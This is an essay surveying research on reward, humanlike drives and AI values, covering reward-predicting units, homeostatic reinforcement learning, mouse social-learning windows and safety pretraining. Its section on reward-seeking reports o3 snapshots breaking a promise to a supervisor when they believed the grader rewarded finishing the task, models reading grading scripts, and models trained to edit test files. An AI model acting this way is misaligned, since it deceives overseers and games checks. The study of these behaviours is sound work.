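Some language models represent how likely they are to succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the units in a layer could predict whether a model would answer correctly, even before it began its answer. When they switched off the 1% of units in a layer that best predicted success in one model trained by reward, its accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tested. Switching off random units left accuracy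 at 74.6%.

Switching off the predictive units in one layer had little effect on the model's recall of facts, so the damage wasn't general. But Xu and colleagues caution that these units may overlap with the most active ones, which could matter for other reasons. Predicting success is also different from wanting it, just as a student can tell that she is about to fail an exam without caring about her marks.

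To test for pursuit, an experimenter has to change what the model believes will earn reward and see whether its behavior follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work, preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure, in its simplest form, is

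gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it does so when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A gap of zero means that the swap made no difference, and a large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reward training that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European law, its choices changed much less over training.

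They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that valued finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader valued finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader valued honesty |
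|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was therefore honest mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that reward training can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about reward, though it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The trend in coding style was also weaker on some tests than on others.

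Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had probably learned a broader tendency to please graders.

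These results don't show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader as a means to some other end, and a model that changes its coding style for the grader can still do the user's task. In one transcript that comes closer to Turner's test, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data indicated that the grader would reward an even one, and a late snapshot of o3 gave an even one. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such choices are.

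Models may also aim at the grader without writing about it. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that some o3 snapshots often looked for the grading script and read it. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's tests of its Claude Fable 5 model. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation to earn reward.

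A robot built on a language model and given humanlike drives might work out early in its training that a detector was scoring smiles, and from then on pursue a high score instead of the smiles. A three-year-old knows nothing about her reward circuits, and by the time she learns about them she will have had years to become attached to her friend.

### Reward combined with search

Byrnes worries most about learners like the second robot. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) applies his warning about ruthlessness to any AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning, by searching through plans, or by both. In one of his examples, an evolutionary algorithm produced a program that won at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by requesting moves so far away that the opposing programs crashed. A more capable AI whose reward came from a supervisor's "approve" button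 might kidnap the supervisor's children to make the supervisor keep the button pressed.

Byrnes largely exempts language models from this argument because he regards them as mainly imitators, though he suspects that reward training makes them somewhat more ruthless. He applies the argument to human brains, but thinks that social drives restrain most people.

Byrnes accepts that trained agents don't literally maximize their reward functions, but he doesn't find this reassuring. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would care whether people lived. If an AI gets its reward when a supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles rather than to want to be nice. The concept of a smile is easier to learn, and smiles come closer in time to the reward and predict it better. So even if Turner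 is right that learners come to want the things that brought reward, the robot could still end up wanting its friend's smile instead of her happiness.

The best reply combines Turner's argument with Byrnes's account of planning. A planner, like the AI that wanted only titanium cubes, can protect its values once it foresees what would change them. If the robot came to care about its friend before it was clever enough to exploit its detector, its planning would help preserve that concern. Turner therefore advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict how pressing it would affect it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

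Most people avoid heroin, which offers some support for this reply. But people also have human social drives, so their example can't show whether foresight would protect kindness in a learner with a cruder drive.

Foresight could also work against the engineer. Byrnes points out that in most designs with a world model, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered does not influence what the AI wants. If the robot's friend had never been bereaved, a drive to comfort the grieving would not yet have shaped the robot's values, and the robot might delete that drive if it could rewrite its own code. The reply also depends on the robot caring about its friend from the start. If Byrnes is right that smiles are easier to learn to want, the robot would come to value smiles first and would use its foresight to protect that value instead.

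## Whether reward comes before or after knowledge of the world

If a learner's planning protects whatever it already values, it matters how much the learner knew when its values first formed. The same drive acts on crude features in a newborn and on a rich world model in a pretrained language model.

### What the order should change

A newborn's drives affect what she learns about as well as what she likes. Byrnes expects a learner that starts from scratch to need a curiosity drive early in training, but doubts that curiosity would be enough. With curiosity alone, it might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. A newborn's preference for faces may help prevent this. Once a learner knows a lot, engineers could probably switch off its curiosity drive, because by then it will have learned that looking for information is useful.

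During pretraining, a language model learns to predict whatever text its developers supply, so no drive directs what it learns about. One commenter on Byrnes's work described pretraining as creating possible behaviors and later reward training as selecting among them. In a brain, reward influences attention and action from the start, so it also changes the experiences from which the brain learns to predict.

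The order can matter even if two learners have the same experiences. Under the simple rule from the discussion of learned predictors, each active concept's weight changes in proportion to the prediction error. Suppose the first learner can detect only smiles when its reward begins. After many happy smiles, the weight on smiling reaches 1. The learner then acquires the concept "my friend is pleased", which is active on the same occasions. Smiles already predict the reward perfectly, so there is no error and the new concept's weight stays at 0. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. A second learner has both concepts before its first reward, so both weights grow together and each ends up at 0.5.

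Now suppose both learners start to meet polite smiles from a friend who isn't pleased, each followed by a happy smile. The learning rate is 0.1. An accurate drive gives a reward of 1 only for the happy smile, while a smile detector gives 1 for both. The weight on the friend's *pleasure* then changes as follows:

| Learner and drive | At the start | After 10 pairs of smiles | After 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
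| Reward came first, accurate drive | 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Knowledge came first, accurate drive | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Reward came first, smile detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge came first, smile detector | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

With an accurate drive, the order of reward and knowledge makes a large difference after ten pairs and almost none after a hundred. A child who is first attached to smiles can therefore come to care about her friend's pleasure, as long as she keeps meeting cases where one occurs without the other and her drive can distinguish them. If the drive is a smile detector instead, the learner that knew more at the start has an advantage but loses it as the rewards continue.

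An early value could last much longer than it does in this calculation if it affected the learner's choices. A child who cared only about smiles might pick friends who smile at everything, and would then have fewer chances to find out which of them were pleased.

### Giving reward to a model that already knows the world

A reader asked Byrnes whether engineers could start with a trained model and add a steering subsystem that points to concepts inside it. The reader imagined a language model playing a text-based game while extra machinery rewarded it and adjusted its connections. Such an agent might have goals from the start and not need a curiosity drive. Byrnes replied that his version of this idea was his plan to mark the concept of human flourishing as desirable. An engineer who did this with the robot could skip the stage at which reward attaches to smiles.

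But when a model has more concepts, the reward can also attach to more wrong ones, such as seeming honest instead of being honest. A young child can't aim to seem honest until she understands that other people can have false beliefs, whereas a language model has read about deception before its first reward.

Byrnes gives a similar example in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Suppose people ask an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and the AI wants its answer to please them soon. At best it will try to convince them that the plan works, whether or not it does. Byrnes doesn't know how to give a ruthless AI a complicated goal described in ordinary language. He has ideas only for goals that are simple or concrete, that come with an immediate test, or that concern people's feelings. A friend's pleasure is a feeling, so it may be an easier goal to give an AI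 than honesty.

The last row of the table suggests that engineers could instead stop the reward while the learner still has a good motive. Byrnes compares reward's effect on an AI's desires to sculpting, and calls it *under-sculpting* when the updates stop too soon. If engineers stopped after ten pairs of smiles, the well-informed learner with the faulty detector would keep a weight of 0.38 on its friend's pleasure instead of 0.01. But stopping at the same point would leave the first learner, whose drive is accurate, at 0.25 instead of 0.98. To choose well, the engineers would have to know whether the reward or the learner's current motives were closer to what they wanted. A concept frozen early may also fit later situations badly, as Byrnes worries.

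People are an imperfect precedent for stopping the reward, since their social drives keep operating throughout life. The pessimist in Byrnes's debate about honesty and power argues that kindness needs occasional reminders, either real approval or getting caught. People do start to behave strangely or badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew had great power for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble", and adds that if people do need reminders, engineers might find the setting responsible and change it in an AI. One politician is weak evidence, and if the pessimist is right, an AI could gradually lose its kindness after the reward stopped.

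### A window for social learning in mice

Brains may limit how much a drive can shape learning late in life. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, reported that mice learn from social reward most readily in adolescence. This is a *critical period*, a stage of development in which the brain is unusually sensitive to a certain kind of experience.

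The experimenters let each mouse explore two kinds of bedding for 30 minutes. The mouse then spent 24 hours on one kind with its cage mates and 24 hours on the other alone. Finally, it explored both again. If it now spent more time on the bedding it had shared, it had learned to associate that bedding with company.

Nardou and colleagues tested about 325 male mice at 14 ages, from 21 to 112 days. The learned preference was strongest at 42 days and had disappeared by 98. Females showed largely the same pattern. Mice aged 42 and 98 days were equally good at learning to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so adults hadn't become worse at learning from every reward.

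The change seems to involve oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. Oxytocin weakens certain connections between neurons in the nucleus accumbens, and it weakened them less in adults than in adolescents. A single dose of MDMA, which triggers the release of oxytocin, restored the adults' social learning. Two days after the injection, 11 adult mice that had received MDMA learned to prefer the shared bedding, while 13 that had received salt water did not. The effect lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. It didn't occur when the mice were alone as they received the drug, or when the experimenters blocked oxytocin receptors. Using light to trigger oxytocin release in the nucleus accumbens had the same effect as the drug.

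In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) found that four other drugs also restored this learning in groups of 9 to 18 adult mice. Ketamine's effect wore off within a week, while psilocybin's lasted two weeks, LSD's three, and ibogaine's at least four. Adult mice evidently keep the ability to learn from company, but something in the mature brain suppresses it.

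When the window opens and closes is less certain. In the 2023 analysis, a curve based on age explained only about 11% of the variation in the mice's scores. *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* reports nearly the opposite pattern, with adolescents forming weaker preferences than adults for most kinds of reward. It warns that tests of this type are sensitive to details of the setup, such as whether an animal already prefers one of the two places.

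If the window is real, it complicates the idea that brains get reward first and knowledge later. Mice reach sexual maturity at about 42 days, three weeks after weaning, and by then they know a good deal about their surroundings. Social reward may therefore influence a learner most after it has built a fairly good world model.

The bedding test also doesn't measure how much a mouse wants company. In the Harvard experiments on loneliness, adult mice still sought out their siblings after a few days apart. A mature brain might keep the drive but attach it to fewer new things, which would be a mild form of stopping the reward early. An engineer could imitate this in almost any network by raising the learning rate for social rewards partway through training and lowering it later.

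### Early and late training in artificial networks

Artificial networks can also become worse at learning, even though nobody designed a critical period into them. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a *primacy bias* in deep reinforcement learning: agents learn too much from their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. A new network could learn well from the experiences a stuck agent had collected, so the problem was the agent's network, not its data. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experiences often solved the problem. Researchers call the more general decline in a network's ability to learn *loss of plasticity*. For this reason, a robot that got reward from its first day might stay attached to smiles even after seeing plenty of evidence that smiles and happiness differ.

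For language models, researchers have mostly varied when a model reads text about values, not when it gets reward. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that safety training may change a model's behavior without changing much underneath if it comes only after pretraining, which is a practical reason to start early. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of small language models with around 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

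In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, varying when they introduced safety material. This material consisted of harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusing harmful requests. They introduced it to one model from the start, and to two others after training on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run. A fourth model trained on only safe text throughout.

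When the models wrote in the ordinary way, the safest were generally those whose safety training began 20% or 60% of the way through training. Starting at the beginning worked best with a method that discards continuations the model itself tends to label as harmful. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more deeply from safety training once it has a stable grasp of language, which would favor teaching knowledge before values. But models that started earlier also got more safety training and less purely safe text, so timing wasn't the only difference. They point out that more safety training didn't consistently make the models safer, which is some evidence that timing matters too.

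*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that starting to add documents about well-behaved AIs late in training worked almost as well as starting early. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included invented articles, stories and other documents in which AIs behaved well in dangerous situations. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI. Before any further training, the extra documents had reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%.

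Tice and colleagues also gave some models these documents only in the last 1% of this training. After identical later training, models trained on such documents throughout made the bad choice 13.2% of the time, and models trained on them only at the end made it 15.2% of the time. The late group was trained on about a tenth as many of the documents, so the groups differed in amount as well as timing. If anything, the result suggests that a small number of good examples has more effect when it comes last.

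The best test of timing so far suggests the opposite. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person comments evaluating about a tenth of the training documents against a fixed set of principles. They trained one model on the comments throughout and another on them only in the final stage, which repeated the documents to give the comments context. Both models learned from the same text overall and then had the same fine-tuning.

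Minder and colleagues tested the models on dilemmas unlike those in their training. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients can still get the drug. In models with 3 billion connection strengths, early comments reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones did. Models that had read the comments from the start also put truthfulness and justice first, while the others favored learning and creativity. After further training on chemistry texts, all the models made worse choices, but the early group still chose better than the others.

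The 19-point advantage was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training, so a model may need to be fairly capable to benefit. The advantage also depended on fine-tuning that matched the style of the comments. Late comments were at least as good at making models resist attempts to trick them into helping with something harmful. Even this experiment doesn't fully isolate timing, because the late model saw the same text but got all its comments close together, during a stage in which developers gradually reduce the learning rate.

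Tice and Minder may have reached different results because their tests required different kinds of generalization. Many of Tice's documents described AIs in situations like those in the test. Minder's comments were judgments of ordinary documents, and the models had to apply the same principles to a new kind of problem. Early training might matter more for that kind of generalization. Neither experiment included a drive, since the models learned only by predicting text.

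Developers give reward later still, in the stages after pretraining. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during those stages. They asked versions of Llama and Qwen 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. This measures the stance a model expresses, which is weaker evidence of its values than evidence that it pursues something for its own sake.

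Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of the fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the models on choices that people or AI systems had made between pairs of answers. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, although one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

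Reward that comes after knowledge of the world can still change a model's values if the preferred answers differ in stance from the rejected ones. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a typical pair expressed much the same opinion and differed mainly in style, so training on them did little to change the model's stance. They then made new pairs for 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. When they marked the supportive answers as better, a training method called DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. Two other methods had less effect: SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO didn't change it.

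PPO includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. The experiment always put fine-tuning first, so it can't show what the reverse order would have done. It does show that late training can change a model's stances considerably if the data and method allow it. If an engineer added a humanlike drive at the end of the robot's training with a strong KL penalty, the robot's values might barely change, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the drive had come too late.

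## Whether humanlike drives need a body to regulate

Many of a child's drives serve her body. Hunger and cold make her act before she starves or freezes, and food becomes less pleasant once she has eaten enough. A household robot has a battery, but it can't starve. If humanlike drives work only in a learner with a body to look after, an engineer who copies them as numbers in a program may leave out what makes them work.

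*Homeostasis* is the process that keeps internal quantities such as energy or temperature near a set level. Researchers disagree about how much of it a machine would need. Some think a simulated body is enough, while others think the machine must be able to come to real harm. The most demanding view is that no program on an ordinary computer can value anything, whatever body it controls.

### Reward for returning to a set level

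Theories of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns a complicated way of getting food. Reinforcement learning explained how it learns, but took the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by calculating the reward from the state of the body. With a single bodily quantity, a simple version is

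need = (set level − current level)²

reward = need before − need after

Keramati and Gutkin call the need a "drive", but the signal that trains the learner is the reduction in it.

Suppose the child is 40 units of energy short of her set level and eats a meal of 30. Her need falls from 1,600 to 100, so her reward is 1,500. If she eats the same meal when she is only 10 units short, she overshoots by 20. Her need rises from 100 to 400, so her reward is −300. Eating only a third of the meal would have given her a reward of 100.

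A reward of one point per unit of food would give her 30 points for either meal and 30 more for every meal after that, so she would never learn to stop. The need for company can also be met, as it was for the lonely Harvard mice after an hour. A robot with a set level for company would visit its friend and leave once it reached that level, whereas a robot rewarded for every minute together would have no reason to leave.

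The learner must also prefer early rewards to late ones. If the child is 40 units short and eats 40 at once, she earns 1,600. If she waits until she is 60 short and then eats 60, she loses 2,000 and later gains 3,600, for the same total of 1,600. Without discounting, she has no reason to avoid going hungry. With γ at 0.9, the later meal counts for only 3,240, so waiting earns 1,240, less than eating at once. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as the learner discounts the future, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set levels over time, with earlier deviations counting more than later ones.

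Needs can also affect one another. The full formula combines several bodily quantities:

need = (Σᵢ |set levelᵢ − current levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, so that a strong need makes satisfying a weaker one less rewarding. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior. Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and the child is 10 units short of company. Making up that shortfall gives a reward of 100 if she isn't hungry, but only about 12 if she is also 20 units short of food. An engineer who copied the child's drive for company but not her hunger would therefore build a robot that wanted company at times when she would not.

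Learners of this kind can also prepare for a need before it arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated learner showed the same pattern.

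Having a body doesn't guarantee that reward will match the body's real needs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food and drink from taste and smell, before digestion. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which supplies no energy. Its sweet taste would lead the brain to overestimate its benefit, much as a photograph of a smile triggers the robot's detector.

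Later work has applied the theory to particular needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain why dopamine responses to salt depend on how much an animal needs salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with deep networks to study eating over long periods.

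### Helping in a simulated body

Hunger alone does not give an agent a reason to feed another. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what else an agent needs in order to share food. They based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and only food restores it. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

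Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that had the food. The first had only its own need. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third couldn't see it, but had half of its partner's need added to its own. The fourth could see its partner's energy and had the added need. All four used ordinary networks trained by PPO, with 20 runs each.

A single-step calculation shows why the added need matters. In this simulation, a low-energy agent's need is 2.94 higher than a high-energy agent's. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food brings a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises the agent's need by 0.29 on average, while eating does not raise it. An agent that considers only itself should therefore always eat, even if it can see that its partner is hungry. If half of the partner's need counts as its own, passing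 the food also lowers the agent's need by 1.47, for a net reduction of 1.18.

As this calculation would suggest, only the agents with the added need learned to keep both animals fed for long. Of these, the ones that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often as a precaution, while those that could see it were better at passing food when their partner was hungry. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), also reported that seeing a partner's need was not enough. Byrnes's ice cream queue illustrates the same difference between knowing what others want and wanting them to have it.

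In another experiment, the agent had to work out its partner's need from the partner's "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. The agent knew its own energy, so it first learned to read its own expressions and then applied what it had learned to its partner. The setting was a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The table shows how long the pairs survived on average.

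| What the agent did with its reading of its partner | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Only observed the partner's need | 342 |
| Added half of the partner's need to its own | 2,147 |
| Did both | 2,812 |

Agents that only observed the need evidently did almost nothing about it, since a partner that started at its set level and was never fed would last about 333 steps. Agents that added the need but had never learned to read expressions still kept their partners alive for 1,628 steps on average, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and do not explain it.

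These experiments show that a network trained by backpropagation can use itself as a template for understanding another agent. Soares doubted that gradient descent would do this unaided, and the experiments leave that doubt unanswered because the designers built in the template. They also gave both agents the same way of turning energy into expressions. Learning to read its own expressions would not teach an agent to read those of another agent that expressed its energy differently.

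The experiments also don't show that an agent needs a body to help. The designers wrote the partner's welfare into the reward, so it is not surprising that the agents promoted it. An agent with no needs of its own and a reward for its partner's energy would presumably have passed food even more readily. The simulated body did create a conflict between the agent's interests and its partner's. It also gave the partner a set energy level, beyond which more food did it no good. That level could also limit how far an agent goes in being kind. Unlike the AI in Byrnes's example, which put everyone on heroin drips, a robot with this drive would lose reward by overfeeding its friend.

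### A machine with something to lose

In the simulations, energy is a number the program tracks. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, wanted machines whose needs were less artificial. They noted that people often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. A living thing has an overriding goal of its own, to stay alive, and Man and Damasio think its feelings are a mental expression of how well it is doing. They proposed building soft-bodied robots that would have to keep themselves within safe limits. Such robots might acquire something like feelings, and so come to care about what they do.

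This requires more than Zador's proposal to give AI a few lasting wants modeled on hunger, because the machine itself must be at risk. In a later paper, *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticized earlier systems whose designers had them keep an arbitrary number within a range and called this "homeostatic". When the number left that range, nothing happened to the system's own workings.

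Their remedy was a network that classified pictures of handwritten digits and could damage its own ability to learn. Taking in a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and taking in one from 5 to 9 raised it. Every so often, the network identified a digit, tested on recent examples whether the predicted change in learning rate would make it more accurate, and took in the digit or refused it. A network that mistook a 9 for a 0 could therefore make a bad choice and become worse at learning, which would make further mistakes more likely.

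Man and colleagues then kept swapping the labels of the digits, so that a picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network continued to improve.

Vulnerability may not have caused the improvement. The comparison networks had either a fixed learning rate or one that changed at random, so none of them was a network that could adjust its rate sensibly but was not vulnerable. Such a network might have done equally well. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two sets of simple images and did not compare their method with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate.

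The experiment does show that vulnerability doesn't require flesh or soft materials. Yoshida and Man define it as a loop in which the body's state affects the ability to look after the body. One of their simulated worlds has such a loop, because an agent whose energy falls too low can't move and must wait for its partner to feed it. Agents whose needs were linked learned to rescue each other. An engineer could give the household robot a similar weakness by slowing its processor as its battery runs low.

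It is less clear that this would make the robot kinder. It would give the robot a reason to protect its battery, perhaps even when doing so harms its friend. Man and colleagues recognize the danger of building robots to preserve themselves. They suggest giving such robots more feelings, so that the robots can comprehend the feelings of others and have empathy. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that comprehension alone would not be enough. Feelings might still help by labeling the concept of a friend's pleasure, as Byrnes proposes.

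### Kiefer's argument from hardware

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts that either kind of machine would value anything if its mind were an ordinary computer program. The argument depends on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the state of a system is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. A component that is equally likely to be in either of two states has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is in one of them 99% of the time, its entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The argument then has five steps:

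1. Physical systems tend toward higher entropy. A living thing channels this tendency into activity, much as a well-laid pile of logs lets a fire grow.
2. The structure that does the channeling also stores what the organism knows. Almost any material can store knowledge, but a desire has to produce action from within.
3. In a brain, random variation among the small parts helps to produce what the whole animal believes and does. This is a form of "mortal computation", in which the software lives or dies with the hardware.
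4. A digital computer has to suppress such variation, because each component must count as exactly 0 or 1. The program and its inputs therefore determine everything a simulated agent does.
5. The agent originates none of its own activity, so it has no desires and values nothing.

Kiefer compares a computer program to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire would burn just as well in another shape, and anything else that glowed would carry the same message.

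Kiefer thinks a set level doesn't solve this problem. A "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than an AI that maximizes paperclips, but a fixed program would still govern it. Kiefer thinks this explains why artificial agents exploit their reward functions, because they have no other source of motivation. People can change what controls them, for example by forming new habits or meditating, and experiments suggest that even inborn fears can change lastingly.

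### Does a desire depend on what it is made of?

Many philosophers would reject the last step. According to *functionalism*, a state is a desire because of what it does, not what it is made of. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen (2023) gives two definitions of this sort, though he is writing about people and animals, not AI. A desire for something gives a creature a reason, or at least a motive, to bring it about. A basic desire also rewards whatever action satisfies it, so the creature learns to repeat that action. Someone who is hungry in a strange city and finds good food down a side street will be more likely to go that way the next time they are hungry there.

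People can feel hungry and still put off eating, as in another of Matthen's examples, where a professor delays lunch because a doctoral examination is about to start. A robot's low-battery signal could work in much the same way. It could send the robot to a charger, help it learn where chargers are, and be overridden if the robot's friend was crying. Matthen's definitions require a psychological state. Someone could still deny that the signal is one, but they would need a reason other than what the robot is made of.

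Kiefer argues that if variation in the neurons is itself the uncertainty in the animal's beliefs, a digital copy can't have exactly the same beliefs. But this would show only that the copy's beliefs were slightly different, not that it wanted nothing.

The argument also leaves unclear how much physical randomness a mind needs. Suppose an engineer replaced the robot's software for generating random numbers with a device that measured electrical noise. The robot would behave as before, as far as anyone could tell. Kiefer counts this change as a first step toward mortal computation, but adds that in living things the variation pervades the whole system. He doesn't say at what point desire would begin, or name anything a robot beyond that point could do that an otherwise identical digital robot couldn't.

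The contrast in self-control is also weaker than it looks. Training changes a network's connections, including those that govern what it pursues. Kiefer replies that some basic rules of the program always stay fixed, but people can't alter the laws of physics that govern their neurons either. He also concedes that when people decide to change themselves, they may be serving a goal they already have. Living brains can also seek reward directly, as addiction shows. Kiefer calls addiction pathological in people, but its existence means that reward hacking alone is poor evidence that a system lacks real desires.

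For the friend, the dispute matters only if it affects what the robot does. If the robot leaves her a present to open after they have parted, she gets the present whether or not Kiefer would say the robot cares. He thinks the robot's behavior would eventually reveal the difference, because behavior that merely looks motivated doesn't reliably carry over to new situations. Researchers could test that prediction without settling what a desire is, but he has not yet offered an experiment that compares digital and analog systems in this way.

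Even if Kiefer is right, the proper hardware would not make a machine kind. He concedes that plankton are "deeply aligned" with people by his standard, because both are living systems with real motivation. Agreement on particular values would depend on a similar culture, history of learning and scale of agency. An engineer who built a robot from living tissue would still have to decide which drives to give it.

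### Balancing needs and long-term aims

A body has many needs, and a learner that met only one of them would soon die. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep needs in balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, chose how much of a resource to consume at each of 100 steps, in ten runs per task. After each step, the models received the current levels and a reward that fell if a level was too high or too low. Random changes also pushed the levels up and down.

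With one need, both models mostly succeeded. With two, they often managed well at first and then pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, but by the end one was 227 above it, while the other was still within 5 units. In another run, the model only had to stop and wait for the level to fall, but it began to take 5 units more almost every time, until it was taking 325 at once and the level was nearly 11,000 above the target.

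A related task had no upper limits. At each step, the models had up to 10 units to divide between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource was worth less than the one before, so it was best to keep the two roughly even. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one resource from the 11th step onward and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit reminder to balance the two helped but didn't eliminate such failures.

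Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have taught the models to add up rewards in a way that gives no reason for balance. Suppose the child is 5 units short of food and 5 short of water, and can take in 10 units in total. With squared needs, taking 5 of each earns 50, while taking 10 of one earns nothing, because she ends up as far above the set level as she was below it. With one point per unit, both choices earn 10. Another possible explanation is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent choices. This might also explain why models that had started to go wrong usually didn't recover, as Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

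Some runs went well to the end, and the researchers published selected failures without overall scores, so the results don't show how common the problem was. The rewards appeared only as text and didn't change the models' connections. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what a system would learn from a homeostatic drive. They are more relevant to an engineer who put a language model in the robot and simply told it what its needs were.

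Keeping bodily needs in balance may still not be enough to guide a life. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, argue that signals such as hunger are mainly reactive and can't settle conflicts between long-term aims, such as achievement and pleasure. They built an agent for a simulated household with seven values, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each value has a fixed weight, and the agent tries to maximize

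total gain = Σ (weight of each value × gain in that value)

If achievement has a weight of 0.8 and pleasure 0.2, a plan that adds 5 units of achievement (a score of 4) beats one that adds 8 units of pleasure (a score of 1.6). A language model proposes and criticizes goals, and a conventional planning program works out the actions. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent, unlike agents driven by needs, pursued coherent long-term plans.

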